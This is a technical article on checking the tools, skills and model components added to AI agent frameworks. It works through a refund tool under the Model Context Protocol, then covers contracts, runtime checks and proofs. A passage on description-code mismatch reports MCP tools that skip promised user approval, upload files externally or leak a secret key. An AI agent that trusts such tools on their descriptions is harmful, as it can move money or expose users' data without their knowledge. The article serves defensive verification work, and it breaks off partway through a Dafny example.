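# Verifying tools, skills and models that are added to AI agent frameworks

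## How components are added to an agent framework

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop: it chooses an action, reads the outcome and chooses again. The model produces only text. An agent framework, also called the harness, is the software around the model. It turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and passes the outcome back to the model. After developers write the framework, other people keep adding to it. These additions, called components, include a connection to a payment system, a folder of instructions for expense claims, and a second model that sorts incoming mail.

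Verifying a component means establishing that it does what its users rely on it to do. Programmers have long done this for ordinary software libraries, where it is easier because someone writes the calls to the library in advance and can test the finished program with those calls in it. In an agent, the model generates the calls during the task, with arguments taken from a customer's message or an earlier result, and it may combine components that were developed independently.

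### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop runs a customer service agent, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The framework sends the model a text called the context, which contains the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools. A tool is a component that takes structured arguments, like a function in a program. The model can either reply to the customer or name a tool and supply its arguments. If it names a tool, the framework runs that tool, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. This loop repeats until the model replies to the customer. In this case, one round might fetch the order and the next might issue a refund, before the model writes an apology.

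The shop's tool for paying money back is `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`, the running example from here on. Its definition could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds a paid order to the customer's original payment method.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1,
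                  "description": "Amount in cents" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "refund_id": { "type": "string" },
      "refunded": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["refund_id", "refunded"]
  }
}
```

The description explains to the model, in natural language, what the tool does. A schema defines the structure of an input or output in a form that a program can check. For a refund tool, a program can use the input schema to reject a call that lacks an order number or gives the amount as "thirty". This check can't catch a refund of 400,000 cents on an order that cost 3,000 cents, because the schema covers only the message and the order's price is in the shop's database.

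### One tool, from publication to use

The definition above follows the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that frameworks use to discover and call tools that separate programs offer. Those programs are called servers, and the part of the framework that communicates with them is called the client. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024. In November 2026 it claimed over 700 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits and more than 10,000 connectors for Claude. According to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, these figures have not been independently verified. The current revision of the protocol is dated 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next revision.

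The shop's engineers put `issue_refund` on an MCP server, and whoever runs the agent registers that server by entering its address in the framework's settings. Before the July revision, the client and server had to start with a handshake, and a session identifier could tie the client to one running copy of the server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. Each request is now self-contained and carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. Every server must also implement a method named `server/discover`, which clients can optionally call to check beforehand what the server supports.

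The client sends a `tools/list` request to learn which tools exist, and the server returns their definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says the list may change over time and may depend on the caller's credentials, but it must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests. A server that follows this rule can't show one list to a person inspecting tools before approval and another to the agent merely because they connected separately, although it can if they present different credentials.

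Clients need not fetch the list every time. The server attaches a lifetime in milliseconds, `ttlMs`, and the client should treat the list as fresh as long as

now < time of receipt + `ttlMs`.

A second field states whether different users may share the stored copy. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) treats the lifetime as a hint, not a guarantee, because the server may change its tools before the lifetime ends. Suppose the lifetime is five minutes, and after two minutes the shop's engineers switch `amount` from cents to whole euros. For up to three more minutes, the framework may keep giving the model the old instruction to use cents. If the model sends 2999, which is a valid integer in either unit, the customer receives €2,999 instead of €29.99.

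Two things reduce this risk. A client can open a stream on which it asks for change notifications, and a notification makes the stored list stale at once, however much of its lifetime remains. Servers that advertise such notifications should send them, though the specification stops short of making them. The other protection is a short lifetime. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python development kit sends a lifetime of zero unless the server's author sets another, so that a client may fetch the list afresh whenever it needs it. (What an operator can do about a server that changes its tools after approval is a larger problem.)

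Next the framework copies the tool's name, description and input schema into the model's context. It can do this for every tool when there are only a handful, but the definitions from several servers crowd out other text. Some frameworks therefore let the model search for tools and load a definition only when needed. Diario TI reports Anthropic's claim that this can cut context use by over 85% in setups with several servers. Two servers may also each offer a tool with the same name, such as `search`, and the client should then tell them apart, for instance by prefixing the name with a server identifier.

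Now the model selects. It produces the name `issue_refund` and a set of arguments, and the client wraps them in a request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 2999 }
  }
}
```

The block omits the version and capability fields that accompany each request. The model took the order number from the customer's message or an earlier lookup, and it worked out the sum itself. If it misread a digit and another order has the resulting number, the request is still well-formed.

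The server must validate the input and apply its access controls before the tool's code runs. It may also request more input, such as a person's confirmation of the refund amount, in which case the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. When the code finishes, the server returns a result and the framework adds it to the context. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error. If the tool rejects the call, for example because the order is already fully refunded, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag. The client should show this result to the model so that the model can correct its arguments and try again.

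With sessions gone, a server that needs to connect one call with a later one returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an argument. The shop could offer another tool, `refund_status(refund_id)`, which works only if the model copies the identifier correctly. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release announcement reports that handles work better than session state hidden in the transport, because the model can see a handle and carry it between tools. The program also now relies on a language model for some of its bookkeeping. The project recommends that a server with authenticated users check at every call that the caller is authorized to use the handle, because having a handle doesn't prove that authorization.

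### Requirements, recommendations and hints

Specifications like the Model Context Protocol use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If a tool declares an output schema, the server must return structured results that fit it, and the client should check that they do. A client that never checks therefore still complies, even though it passes a faulty server's malformed results straight to the model. The protocol also recommends, but does not require, user confirmation before sensitive operations, timeouts and logs of tool use. The project maintains a conformance suite that can test servers against some of the requirements.

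Even a client that checks everything can confirm little about the refund, because the result `{"refund_id": "r_77", "refunded": 2999}` fits the output schema whether or not any money has moved. Specifying that the money must move would require a contract, which states what the caller must ensure before the call and what the tool must then deliver. MCP tool definitions have no field for a contract.

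Tools can carry annotations, which are optional remarks about their behaviour. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes the four that bear on risk: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is harmless, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. A tool without annotations is assumed to be risky on all four counts. For `issue_refund`, the main concern is the annotation about repeated calls. If the server wrongly marks the tool as safe to repeat and the network drops a response, a client may call it again and the shop will pay the refund twice.

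Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The resulting compromise treats every annotation as a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it. Clients therefore have to decide whether to trust the server rather than the individual tool. According to the same post, most clients trust any server that has been installed and make no finer distinctions afterwards.

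### Skills

A skill gives an agent instructions for doing a job, whereas a tool is something the agent can call. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out the common format for a skill, which is a folder containing a file named `SKILL.md`. The file opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by instructions in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on their form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. A skill for the shop might contain instructions to look up the order, ask for a photograph if the goods arrived damaged, consult a supervisor for anything older than 30 days, and otherwise call `issue_refund` with the price paid.

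Agents load skills in stages to save space in the context. At startup, the framework loads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a fragment of one). When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the full instructions, and it opens scripts and other files only as it needs them. The agent may therefore never use a skill with a poor description, even if its instructions are good.

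*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of research on skills, defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is a condition on the agent's observations and goal that determines whether the skill applies. The policy π maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to another skill. T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface, which consists of a name, parameters and a return type. The folder format is looser than this definition. It has no fields for parameters, a return type or a stopping condition. C is a sentence or two in the description, and T, if there is one, is somewhere in the instructions. The format's reference validator checks that the opening fields are valid and follow the naming rules, so a skill with instructions to refund every order twice would pass.

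On 24 November 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that lets MCP servers supply skills to Claude along with tools. According to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026), these skills update with the server and the user installs nothing, so the operator of a payment server can change both the payment tool and the instructions on when to pay. Diario TI notes that the announcement gives no details of how such instructions are reviewed.

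### Tools that a model writes for itself

People write most tools and skills, but an agent can also write its own and keep them. An early example is Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the video game Minecraft. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, a curriculum component proposes increasingly difficult tasks. When the agent succeeds at a task that is new to it, the solution becomes a candidate for a code library. On later tasks, the agent retrieves and runs stored programs instead of working everything out again. Voyager itself determines whether an attempt succeeded, which Jiang and colleagues call self-verification.

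Such libraries have multiplied since. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on libraries that change over time and on related topics. Two of the papers date from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. AgentFactory, a recent system, stores skills as Python code with MCP, and a meta-agent, which oversees other agents, inspects new skills to decide whether to admit them to the library. Live-SWE, also recent, stores code snippets and decides whether to admit each one by rollout, in which the agent runs with the snippet and the result counts for or against it.

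In the shop, an agent that had dealt with many broken lamps might write `refund_damaged_item(order_id)`, which looks up the price and calls `issue_refund` with it. The same model would write both the code and the description, and would later rely on that description when choosing tools. If the model misunderstands something, for example by assuming that the listed price includes the customer's discount, the code and the description will contain the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it.

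### Code, instructions and weights

Li counts six meanings of the word "skill" in current papers. For checking components, it is enough to group these meanings into three kinds, according to what a person can inspect.

The rules of a programming language fix what code means, so an analyst who reads `issue_refund` can work out what it will do with an input that nobody has tried. Instructions are just as readable, but their effect depends on the model that interprets them. If a newer model replaces that one, the agent may treat "consult a supervisor for anything older than 30 days" differently, even though the file hasn't changed. Trained weights are the numbers inside a model, and an analyst can learn very little by reading them. Components made of trained weights include classifiers, such as one that flags fraudulent refund requests, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained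 on top of an existing model. Li's comparison of some three dozen methods reflects these differences. Stored code is checked with unit tests or trial runs, while written instructions are mostly checked with a rubric-based judge, a benchmark or some indirect sign of usefulness. For trained adapters, the table marks no inspection and lists only a behavioural probe, which involves giving the component inputs and observing what it does.

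Many components are mixtures. A skill folder can contain scripts, and a tool that looks like plain code may call a language model. Whether someone can inspect a component also depends on their access to it. The shop's engineers can read the code of `issue_refund`, but a company that connects its own agent to the shop's server gets only the tool's definition and results. As with a model's weights, the company can't find out how the tool works by reading it.

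### Verification and testing

These differences limit what anyone can claim about a component. Let P be the set of permitted inputs, f the component, and let R(x, y) hold when y is a right result for input x. Verification in the strict sense establishes that

R(x, f(x)) for every x in P.

Testing establishes R(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) only for the inputs x₁, …, xₙ that were tried. Much of the literature on agents uses "verify" for both testing and proof, and Li's survey counts unit tests and even a language model's verdict as verifiers. A component described as "verified" may therefore not have been proved correct for all inputs.

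Suppose the code of `issue_refund` compares the requested amount with the price of the order but ignores earlier refunds on it. A tester runs 200 calls, each on a fresh order, some below the price and some above, and all give the right result. Then a customer with an order of 3,000 cents gets 2,000 back for a scratch and another 2,000 a week later. An attempt to prove that total refunds never exceed the price would have failed on this case, because the proof has to cover orders with earlier refunds. The input x here includes the state of the shop's records as well as the two arguments, which is easy to forget when writing tests.

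When P is small enough to test every input in it, testing amounts to verification, provided that the component always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so one successful run of a skill is evidence only about that run, and a tester who wants more has to repeat it and estimate how often it succeeds. A proof about `issue_refund` holds only under its assumptions, for instance that the payment provider carries out the transfers it confirms, and it covers only the property that someone wrote down.

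### Choosing from text

Better proofs about code would still leave a problem, because the model decides whether to call `issue_refund` based on the tool's name, schema and one-sentence description, not its code. If two servers offered tools with identical definitions but only one checked for earlier refunds, the model would have no basis for choosing between them. Conversely, rewriting the description without changing the code may change when the agent uses the tool.

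An agent handles refunds correctly only if the tool's code does what its description leads a reader to expect and the model interprets that description as its author intended. MCP has no mechanism that checks either condition. The description "Refunds a paid order" doesn't specify whether the tool refuses sums above the price, whether it can refund part of an order, or whether a second call pays again. An engineer could open the source file to find out, but the model has to guess or call the tool and see what it refunds.

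## What a specification of a component can say

A specification of a component defines which behaviour is correct. A component conforms to the specification if everything it can do is correct by that definition. One specification is stronger than another if it rules out all the behaviour the other rules out, and more. The description "Refunds a paid order to the customer's original payment method" is weak because it arguably allows a tool to pay the customer twice on every call.

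Developers can choose among five kinds of specification, which differ in how much they can cover. A schema covers one message, and a description covers whatever its author mentioned. A contract relates the shop's records before and after a call, a statement of effects covers everything else the call might affect, and a history rule covers a whole series of calls. The table gives an example of each for `issue_refund`.

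| Kind | Example for `issue_refund` | Rules out | Lets through | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | `amount` is an integer of at least 1 | "thirty", −5, a missing order number | 400,000 cents back on a 3,000-cent order | Any program that sees the message |
| Description | "Refunds a paid order to the customer's original payment method" | A tool that issues store credit | A second payment on every call | A person or a language model, by judgement |
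| Contract | The amount is at most what remains of the price, and the refunded total rises by exactly that amount | Overpayment, underpayment, refunds on unknown orders | A change to some other customer's order | Anyone who can read the order's records before and after the call |
| Effects | The tool writes only to the refund ledger | Deleting the order, sending the customer's address elsewhere | The wrong sum in the ledger | Anyone who can read the code or restrict the tool's access |
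| History rule | An order's refunded total never falls | A later correction that erases a refund | A total that rises too far | Anyone who sees every change to the total |

A component can meet the requirements in the later rows without meeting those in the earlier ones. For example, a tool that writes only to the refund ledger can still write the wrong amount there. A careful specification therefore combines several kinds of requirement.

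### Schemas and descriptions

According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision now lets tool authors use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard. The shop could, for example, require a `reason` field whenever `amount` exceeds 10,000. But each schema still describes a single message, so the output schema can't require `refunded` to equal the `amount` in the request message.

Many tool definitions don't include even the limited information that the format allows. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,856 tool definitions, collected by connecting a client to 100 open-source MCP servers that were chosen by their popularity on GitHub. All the tools had an input schema, but only 234 (13%) had an output schema. For the rest, a client has no declared structure to compare the results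 with. About 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, another 28% added conditions on its use, and 7% included security restrictions. Parameter descriptions were more informative, and for 77% of tools they included some constraint.

A prose description can express anything that the other kinds of specification can, including a contract term such as "Never refunds more than the customer paid". But prose has no fixed meaning that a program could test. For example, two readers may disagree about whether "paid" includes the shipping charge.

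### Contracts

The caller's half of a contract is called the precondition P, and the component's half the postcondition Q. The usual notation, {P} c {Q}, goes back to work by the computer scientist Tony Hoare in 1969. It means that if P holds when c starts, Q holds when c finishes. Let paid(o) be the sum the customer paid for order o, r(o) the total refunded on it before the call, and r′(o) the total afterwards. For a call with order o and amount a, the contract of `issue_refund` is:

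P: o exists, a > 0, and a ≤ paid(o) − r(o)

Q: r′(o) = r(o) + a

In the earlier example, a customer with a 3,000-cent order has received 2,000 back and asks for another 2,000. Only 1,000 remains, so the precondition P fails. A contract does not restrict what a component does when the caller has broken the precondition, so the faulty version of `issue_refund`, which ignores earlier refunds, pays out the second 2,000 and still conforms to the contract.

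In ordinary software this division of labour is reasonable, because the programmer who writes the call can make sure that P holds. A language model that hasn't looked up the earlier refunds can't. For an agent's tools it is therefore safer to specify both cases:

- If P holds, r′(o) = r(o) + a and the tool reports success.
- If P does not hold, r′(o) = r(o) and the tool reports an error.

The faulty version violates this stronger contract the first time it pays out too much.

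The word "exactly" matters in the postcondition. The weaker condition r′(o) ≥ r(o) would be true of the correct tool, but also of one that refunds double the amount and one that never refunds anything. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for postconditions that language models write, therefore scores correctness and completeness separately. It measures completeness by making defective copies of a piece of code, called mutants, and checking how many of them the postcondition rejects. The paper calls this a proxy, since the result depends on which mutants someone thought of. The equation r′(o) = r(o) + a would reject both of the faulty tools above, but not a mutant that makes the correct refund and also credits a stranger's order.

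A framework can check contracts while the agent runs. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of facts it has verified. Before each call, the system removes from the model's choices every tool whose precondition fails on that record. After the call, it tests the result against the postcondition, and if the test fails, it discards the result and leaves the record unchanged. On a set of tasks with real MCP servers, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with both checks. Without precondition checks the rate was 52.5%, without postcondition checks 46.2%, and with neither 37.6%. The checks rejected 29.4% of attempted calls, most often because the model had invented a value such as an identifier.

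However, these postconditions apply to what the tool returns, not what it did, so a refund that never moved any money can still pass. If the tool pays too much and reports it accurately, the framework can discard the report but can't retrieve the money. To check Q itself, someone has to read r(o) before and after the call. The shop can do this in its own database. An outside company would have to query the shop's server, perhaps through another tool, and so would rely on the server it was trying to check.

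### Effects and history rules

The mutant that credits a stranger's order shows why a contract needs a statement of effects. An effect is any change or flow of data that a component causes beyond the value it returns. Suppose the shop's payment system pays out every new entry in the refund ledger, so that the tool only has to add the entry. Then the statement "writes only to the refund ledger" means that

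x′ = x for every record x outside the ledger,

and that the tool sends no data anywhere else. To exclude the stranger's credit, which is also a ledger entry, the statement has to be narrower and permit only an entry for order o.

MCP's annotations are yes-or-no values, so a server can declare that a tool only adds data but can't specify which data. In its post on annotations, the Model Context Protocol project proposes asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, the project recommends enforcing it elsewhere, for instance through authorization or the runtime. The ledger rule is of this type, and the shop could enforce it by giving the tool a database account that can write only to one table.

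*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of the contracts around a program's calls to language models, grades a constraint as prompt-only if the program only states it to the model, code-checked if the program tests it, and capability-bound if nothing in the system could violate it. The same scale works for tools. To prevent refunds above the price, the shop can write the limit into a skill, have the server reject larger amounts, or replace the tool with `refund_in_full(order_id)`, which doesn't let the model choose the amount.

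A history rule constrains the sequence of states over time. If r₁(o), r₂(o), … are the successive refunded totals of an order, the rule is

rᵢ(o) ≤ rⱼ(o) whenever i < j.

If `issue_refund` were the only component that changed the total, its contract would already guarantee this. But other components may write to the same records. Suppose an order of 3,000 cents has been fully refunded and a faulty data import resets its total to zero. The next request for 3,000 meets the precondition, the tool pays, and the postcondition holds. The customer has received the price twice, although every call to `issue_refund` conformed to its contract. Only someone who sees all the changes can notice the fall from 3,000 to zero. (Checking rules over several calls while an agent runs needs separate techniques.)

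### Contracts for skills

A skill needs a different kind of contract because the agent carries out its instructions itself. Even if a framework has loaded the shop's refund skill, the agent may not have followed it. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 agent systems and 51 papers and derives ten design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems. One of them, the verifiable skill contract, attaches explicit criteria to a skill and has a separate verifier check whether they were met, using evidence from the run rather than the agent's own claim of success.

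For the shop, one criterion could be that if an order is more than 30 days old, a supervisor's approval must appear in the log before the call to `issue_refund`. The verifier records a status such as passed, failed, inconclusive or verifier error. If the log had a gap where the approval should be, the status would be inconclusive. A framework that recorded only success and failure would have to misreport this case.

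A verifier can check a skill in three main ways. It can check the inputs and outputs when the agent invokes the skill, check intermediate steps, or run the skill on reference tasks before anyone uses it. ContractSkill, a research system for skills that operate websites, checks intermediate steps by comparing assertions with what is on the page. A failed assertion shows which step went wrong, so the skill is easier to repair. Trial runs on reference tasks show only how the skill performed under those conditions.

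Xia and colleagues note that the known uses are mainly research systems, and that the verifier must itself be maintained and trusted. A criterion can also be too strict. One that requires a photograph of every damaged item would fail an agent that sensibly skipped the photograph because the courier had already confirmed the damage.

### Conformance and fitness for purpose

A component conforms if it meets its specification. Whether the specification captures what users need is a separate question, usually called fitness for purpose. If the shop's policy is to give store credit for sale items, `issue_refund` can meet its full contract on a sale item and still do the wrong thing. If the customer wanted a replacement lamp, the agent was wrong to call `issue_refund`. Checking the tool against its contract will not reveal either mistake.

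*Intent Formalization* (2026) uses "intent formalization" to mean turning what a user wants into a checkable statement, and treats measuring a specification's quality as an open problem. One practical method is to test the specification on cases where people already know the answer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote contracts for 110 programs. An automatic verifier sometimes accepted the code as meeting its contract even though tests showed that the postcondition was wrong or too weak. The tests were even more useful when they included statements that should fail.

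The shop could do the same before looking at any code. One of its cases would be a request to refund 2,000 cents on a 3,000-cent order when 2,000 cents have already been refunded. A specification that permits this refund is wrong, whatever the tool does.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

An agent relies on a tool's description as if it were a specification. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the code fails to conform. They count a tool's name and input schema as part of its description, because the model sees them too. Let Φ_claim be the functionality that the description claims and Φ_act the functionality that the code has, and let Ψ_claim and Ψ_act be the claimed and actual effects. A tool is inconsistent if

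Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim,

where the second condition means that the code has at least one effect that the description doesn't disclose. The definition treats function and effects differently. A tool with less functionality than its description claims is inconsistent, but a tool with fewer effects is not.

The study divides inconsistencies into seven subtypes, which could look like this for the refund tool:

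| Subtype | Example for `issue_refund` |
|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | It also cancels the rest of the order |
| Overclaimed functionality | The description promises a check for earlier refunds that the code lacks |
| Misclaimed functionality | It issues a voucher instead of a refund |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description is only "Handles order payments" |
| Resource overconsumption | It rereads the shop's entire order history on each call |
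| State mutation | It marks the customer's account as suspicious |
| Data leakage | It sends the customer's details to an analytics company |

The detector DCIChecker looks for tools whose descriptions don't match their code. It first locates each tool in a server's source code and collects its main function, the helper functions it calls (up to three levels deep) and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then gives the description and this code to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two separate prompts, one asking whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers agree, including on the subtype, the detector accepts the verdict. Otherwise, a third prompt gives the model both lines of reasoning and asks for a final decision.

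DCIChecker flagged 1,907 (9.93%) of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. But 2,170 of the 19,200 tools had no description, so there was nothing to compare. Of the 17,030 tools with descriptions, it flagged 11.20%. It flagged at least one tool on 35% of the servers, and about 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases, and undeclared effects made up about a quarter. According to its description, one tool for a currency exchange asked for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order, but its code submitted the order directly. Another was supposed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. A third was supposed to only echo a message but added a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. Some of these mismatches may be deliberate, but a developer can also cause one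 by changing the code and forgetting to update the description.

### What a model's verdict is worth

The 9.93% figure comes from a language model's verdicts, so its accuracy depends on the model's. Two authors independently checked 400 of the verdicts by hand, and a third researcher settled their disagreements. In this sample, 96.00% of the tools the detector flagged were inconsistent (its precision), and it flagged 97.46% of the inconsistent tools (its recall).

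The recall figure is too high as an estimate for the whole collection. The sample had 200 tools that the detector flagged and 200 that it passed, but in the collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. The hand check found five inconsistent tools among the 200 passed ones, or 2.5%. If the same rate holds for all 15,123 tools that the detector passed, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools, and its recall is closer to 83%. About 13% of the tools with descriptions would then be inconsistent, so the published share is more likely to be too low than too high. The recall estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five missed tools, and a 95% interval for the miss rate gives a recall between roughly 68% and 94%.

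The wording of the question also had a large effect. With the direct prompt alone, the model found 47% of the inconsistent tools in the sample. With the reverse prompt alone, it found all of them, but more than a fifth of the tools it flagged were false positives. The two prompts gave different answers so often that 38% of the pairs went to arbitration. A different set of prompts might well have produced a different percentage, even though the researchers ran the model at its most repeatable setting.

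The claimed functionality Φ_claim is not written down as a set, so someone has to infer what the description leads a reader to expect. The reader that matters is a language model, which is a reason to accept a language model as the judge. This argument is weaker for code, which has a definite meaning that the judge can misread, and for vague descriptions. On artificial examples, DCIChecker found 38 to 40 of the 40 cases in every subtype except ambiguity, where it found 26.

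A judge that reads the code may also treat the code's behavior as correct. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model became worse at recognizing correct test assertions when the accompanying code contained a bug, because it reasoned from the code. The model in that study is old, but the reverse prompt in DCIChecker addresses the same tendency. For an organization deciding whether to connect a server, a flag from such a detector is a good reason to read the code. A pass is weaker evidence, since the model may have missed problems.

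### Contracts inferred from evidence

Since MCP has no field for contracts, someone would have to write one for every tool and update it whenever the tool changed. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, have a language model infer the contracts instead. Their contracts have the form

c = (R, E, ρ, k),

where R is the set of facts that must be available before the call, E the set of facts that the call produces, ρ a risk label, and k an optional cost. For `issue_refund`, R might contain an order number and a confirmed payment, E might contain a refund number, and ρ would be "high". The rule that the amount may not exceed what remains of the price has no place in this format, because a fact is either available or not.

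The model infers a contract from the tool's name, description, schema and documentation, and from execution traces, which record the state before and after past calls. The contract's wording is then mapped onto a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" and "event ID" are treated as the same fact. At each step, the framework uses the contracts to show the agent only the tools whose requirements are met and whose results the task needs next.

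Babu and Iyer tested this on 102 tasks with 100 artificial tools for calendars, email and files. On average across four models, agents completed 98.0% of the tasks with inferred contracts and 99.0% with handmade ones. With all 100 tools visible and no filter, they completed 77.5% and used about ten times as many tokens. These averages exclude a fifth model, which failed nearly every task even with the handmade contracts.

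The best contracts inferred from documentation alone allowed the right next tool in 84.1% of steps, while those that also drew on traces allowed it in every step. For instance, the documentation of a calendar search suggests that it returns a list of events, but the next tool needs the identifier of one event. The traces show that the search supplies this identifier. Most of the traces came from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so the perfect score should be read with some caution.

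The 0.980 score measures whether agents chose the right tools. The tools' actions were simulated, so a refund tool that overpaid every customer would not have lowered it.

### Whether inferred contracts preserve bugs

A contract learned from a component's behaviour can turn the component's bugs into its specification. For example, the traces of the `issue_refund` version that ignores earlier refunds include a successful refund of 2,000 cents on an order that had only 1,000 left to refund. A system that could express amounts would infer the precondition a ≤ paid(o), which this trace satisfies, so the faulty tool would conform to its contract. If an engineer later repairs the tool, it will reject a call that the contract permits, and a checker will report the repair as a fault.

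Research on generated tests, which face the same difficulty, supports the objection. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which generating tests from faulty code lowered the fault detection rate from 25% to about 14%. It also notes that the usual evaluation methods can favor tests with wrong expectations, because those tests pass on the faulty code.

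One remedy is to hide the code from the model. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), a language model wrote a contract from only a function's signature and documentation. CrossHair, a program that searches for inputs that break a contract, then found a real bug in a function for computing angles. Had the model been given the code, it might have written the bug into the contract. But this approach depends on informative documentation, and two-thirds of the popular MCP tools have descriptions that state only their basic function. Detection rates are also modest so far. *Intent Formalization* reports that postconditions generated from natural-language descriptions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large Java collection.

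The objection matters more for some uses of a contract than for others. Contract2Tool uses contracts to predict which tool will supply the next piece of information, and for that it needs a record of how tools actually behave. Such a record would also help the shop notice that a tool has changed, but it is misleading if someone treats it as evidence that the tool is correct. Babu and Iyer themselves recommend human review, particularly for tools that send, delete or share data.

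Contract2Tool merges documentation and traces into one contract, which hides any disagreement between them. The shop could instead infer a separate contract from each and compare them. If the documentation yields "at most the sum not yet refunded" and the traces yield "at most the price", the difference shows where the bug is, but not which version is right. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), whose contracts also come from a language model, deals with this by auditing every finding and requiring an executable witness, a concrete run that shows the failure. For the refund tool, the witness would be two refunds of 2,000 cents on one 3,000-cent order, which an engineer at the shop could run and recognize as wrong.

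## Proving that model-written code meets its contract

Once `issue_refund` has a contract, the shop can try to prove that the code meets it for every input, including those that no tester thought of. This is called deductive verification. A tool derives logical conditions from the code and its contract, and the code meets the contract if all the conditions are true. For decades this was so expensive that people did it only for critical programs such as compilers and operating system kernels. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the usual ratio as three to ten lines of proof for each line of code. Language models can now write many of these proofs, some for about a dollar each.

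### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that limits all such work. A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and meeting the refund contract is one example. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial property, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has it.

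The reason is that, for any program q, we can build a refund tool that first runs q, ignores its output and then makes a correct refund. This tool meets its contract only if q finishes, because otherwise the customer never gets the money. A procedure that could determine which refund tools are correct could therefore also determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

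The theorem doesn't rule out proving that one particular refund tool is correct, or building a checker that is useful but imperfect. A checker may reject some correct programs, as long as it never accepts a wrong one. A programming language may leave out features that are hard to analyse, or the checker may require whoever supplies the code to supply a proof too. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, combines these approaches. Developers write hints for the proof next to the code, and the verifier rejects any method it can't prove correct, including one with a loop that it can't show will end. A rejection may therefore mean that the code is wrong, or only that nobody has found the proof yet.

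### Code that comes with its proof

The computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code in 1997. As *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes it, the consumer publishes a safety policy, and an untrusted producer has to send its code with a proof that the code satisfies the policy. The consumer's checker derives from the received code the condition that has to be true, then checks that the proof establishes it. If someone changes the code on the way, the condition usually changes too and the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the changed code also satisfies the policy.

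Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical. The checker can therefore be small, and the consumer doesn't need to trust the producer or the producer's tools. This suits code written by a language model, because the model can produce a faulty program and a convincing explanation of why it works. A person who reads both carefully may spend more time than the model saved. The proof checker's result doesn't depend on the explanation or on how many attempts the model needed to find the proof.

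Proof-carrying code requires the consumer to have the code, and a company that connects its agent to the shop's server doesn't get the server's code. The method is a better fit for components that people install themselves and for programs that an agent writes for its own library. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* proposes a variant for when the consumer doesn't have the code, in which an agent attaches a short cryptographic certificate to an action to prove that the action satisfies an agreed condition.

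### The refund tool, from contract to proof

Here is the refund tool in Dafny, reduced to a single order. `paid` is the price, `before` is the total refunded so far and `after` is the new total.

```dafny
method IssueRefund(paid: int, before: int, amount: int)
  returns (ok: bool, after: int)
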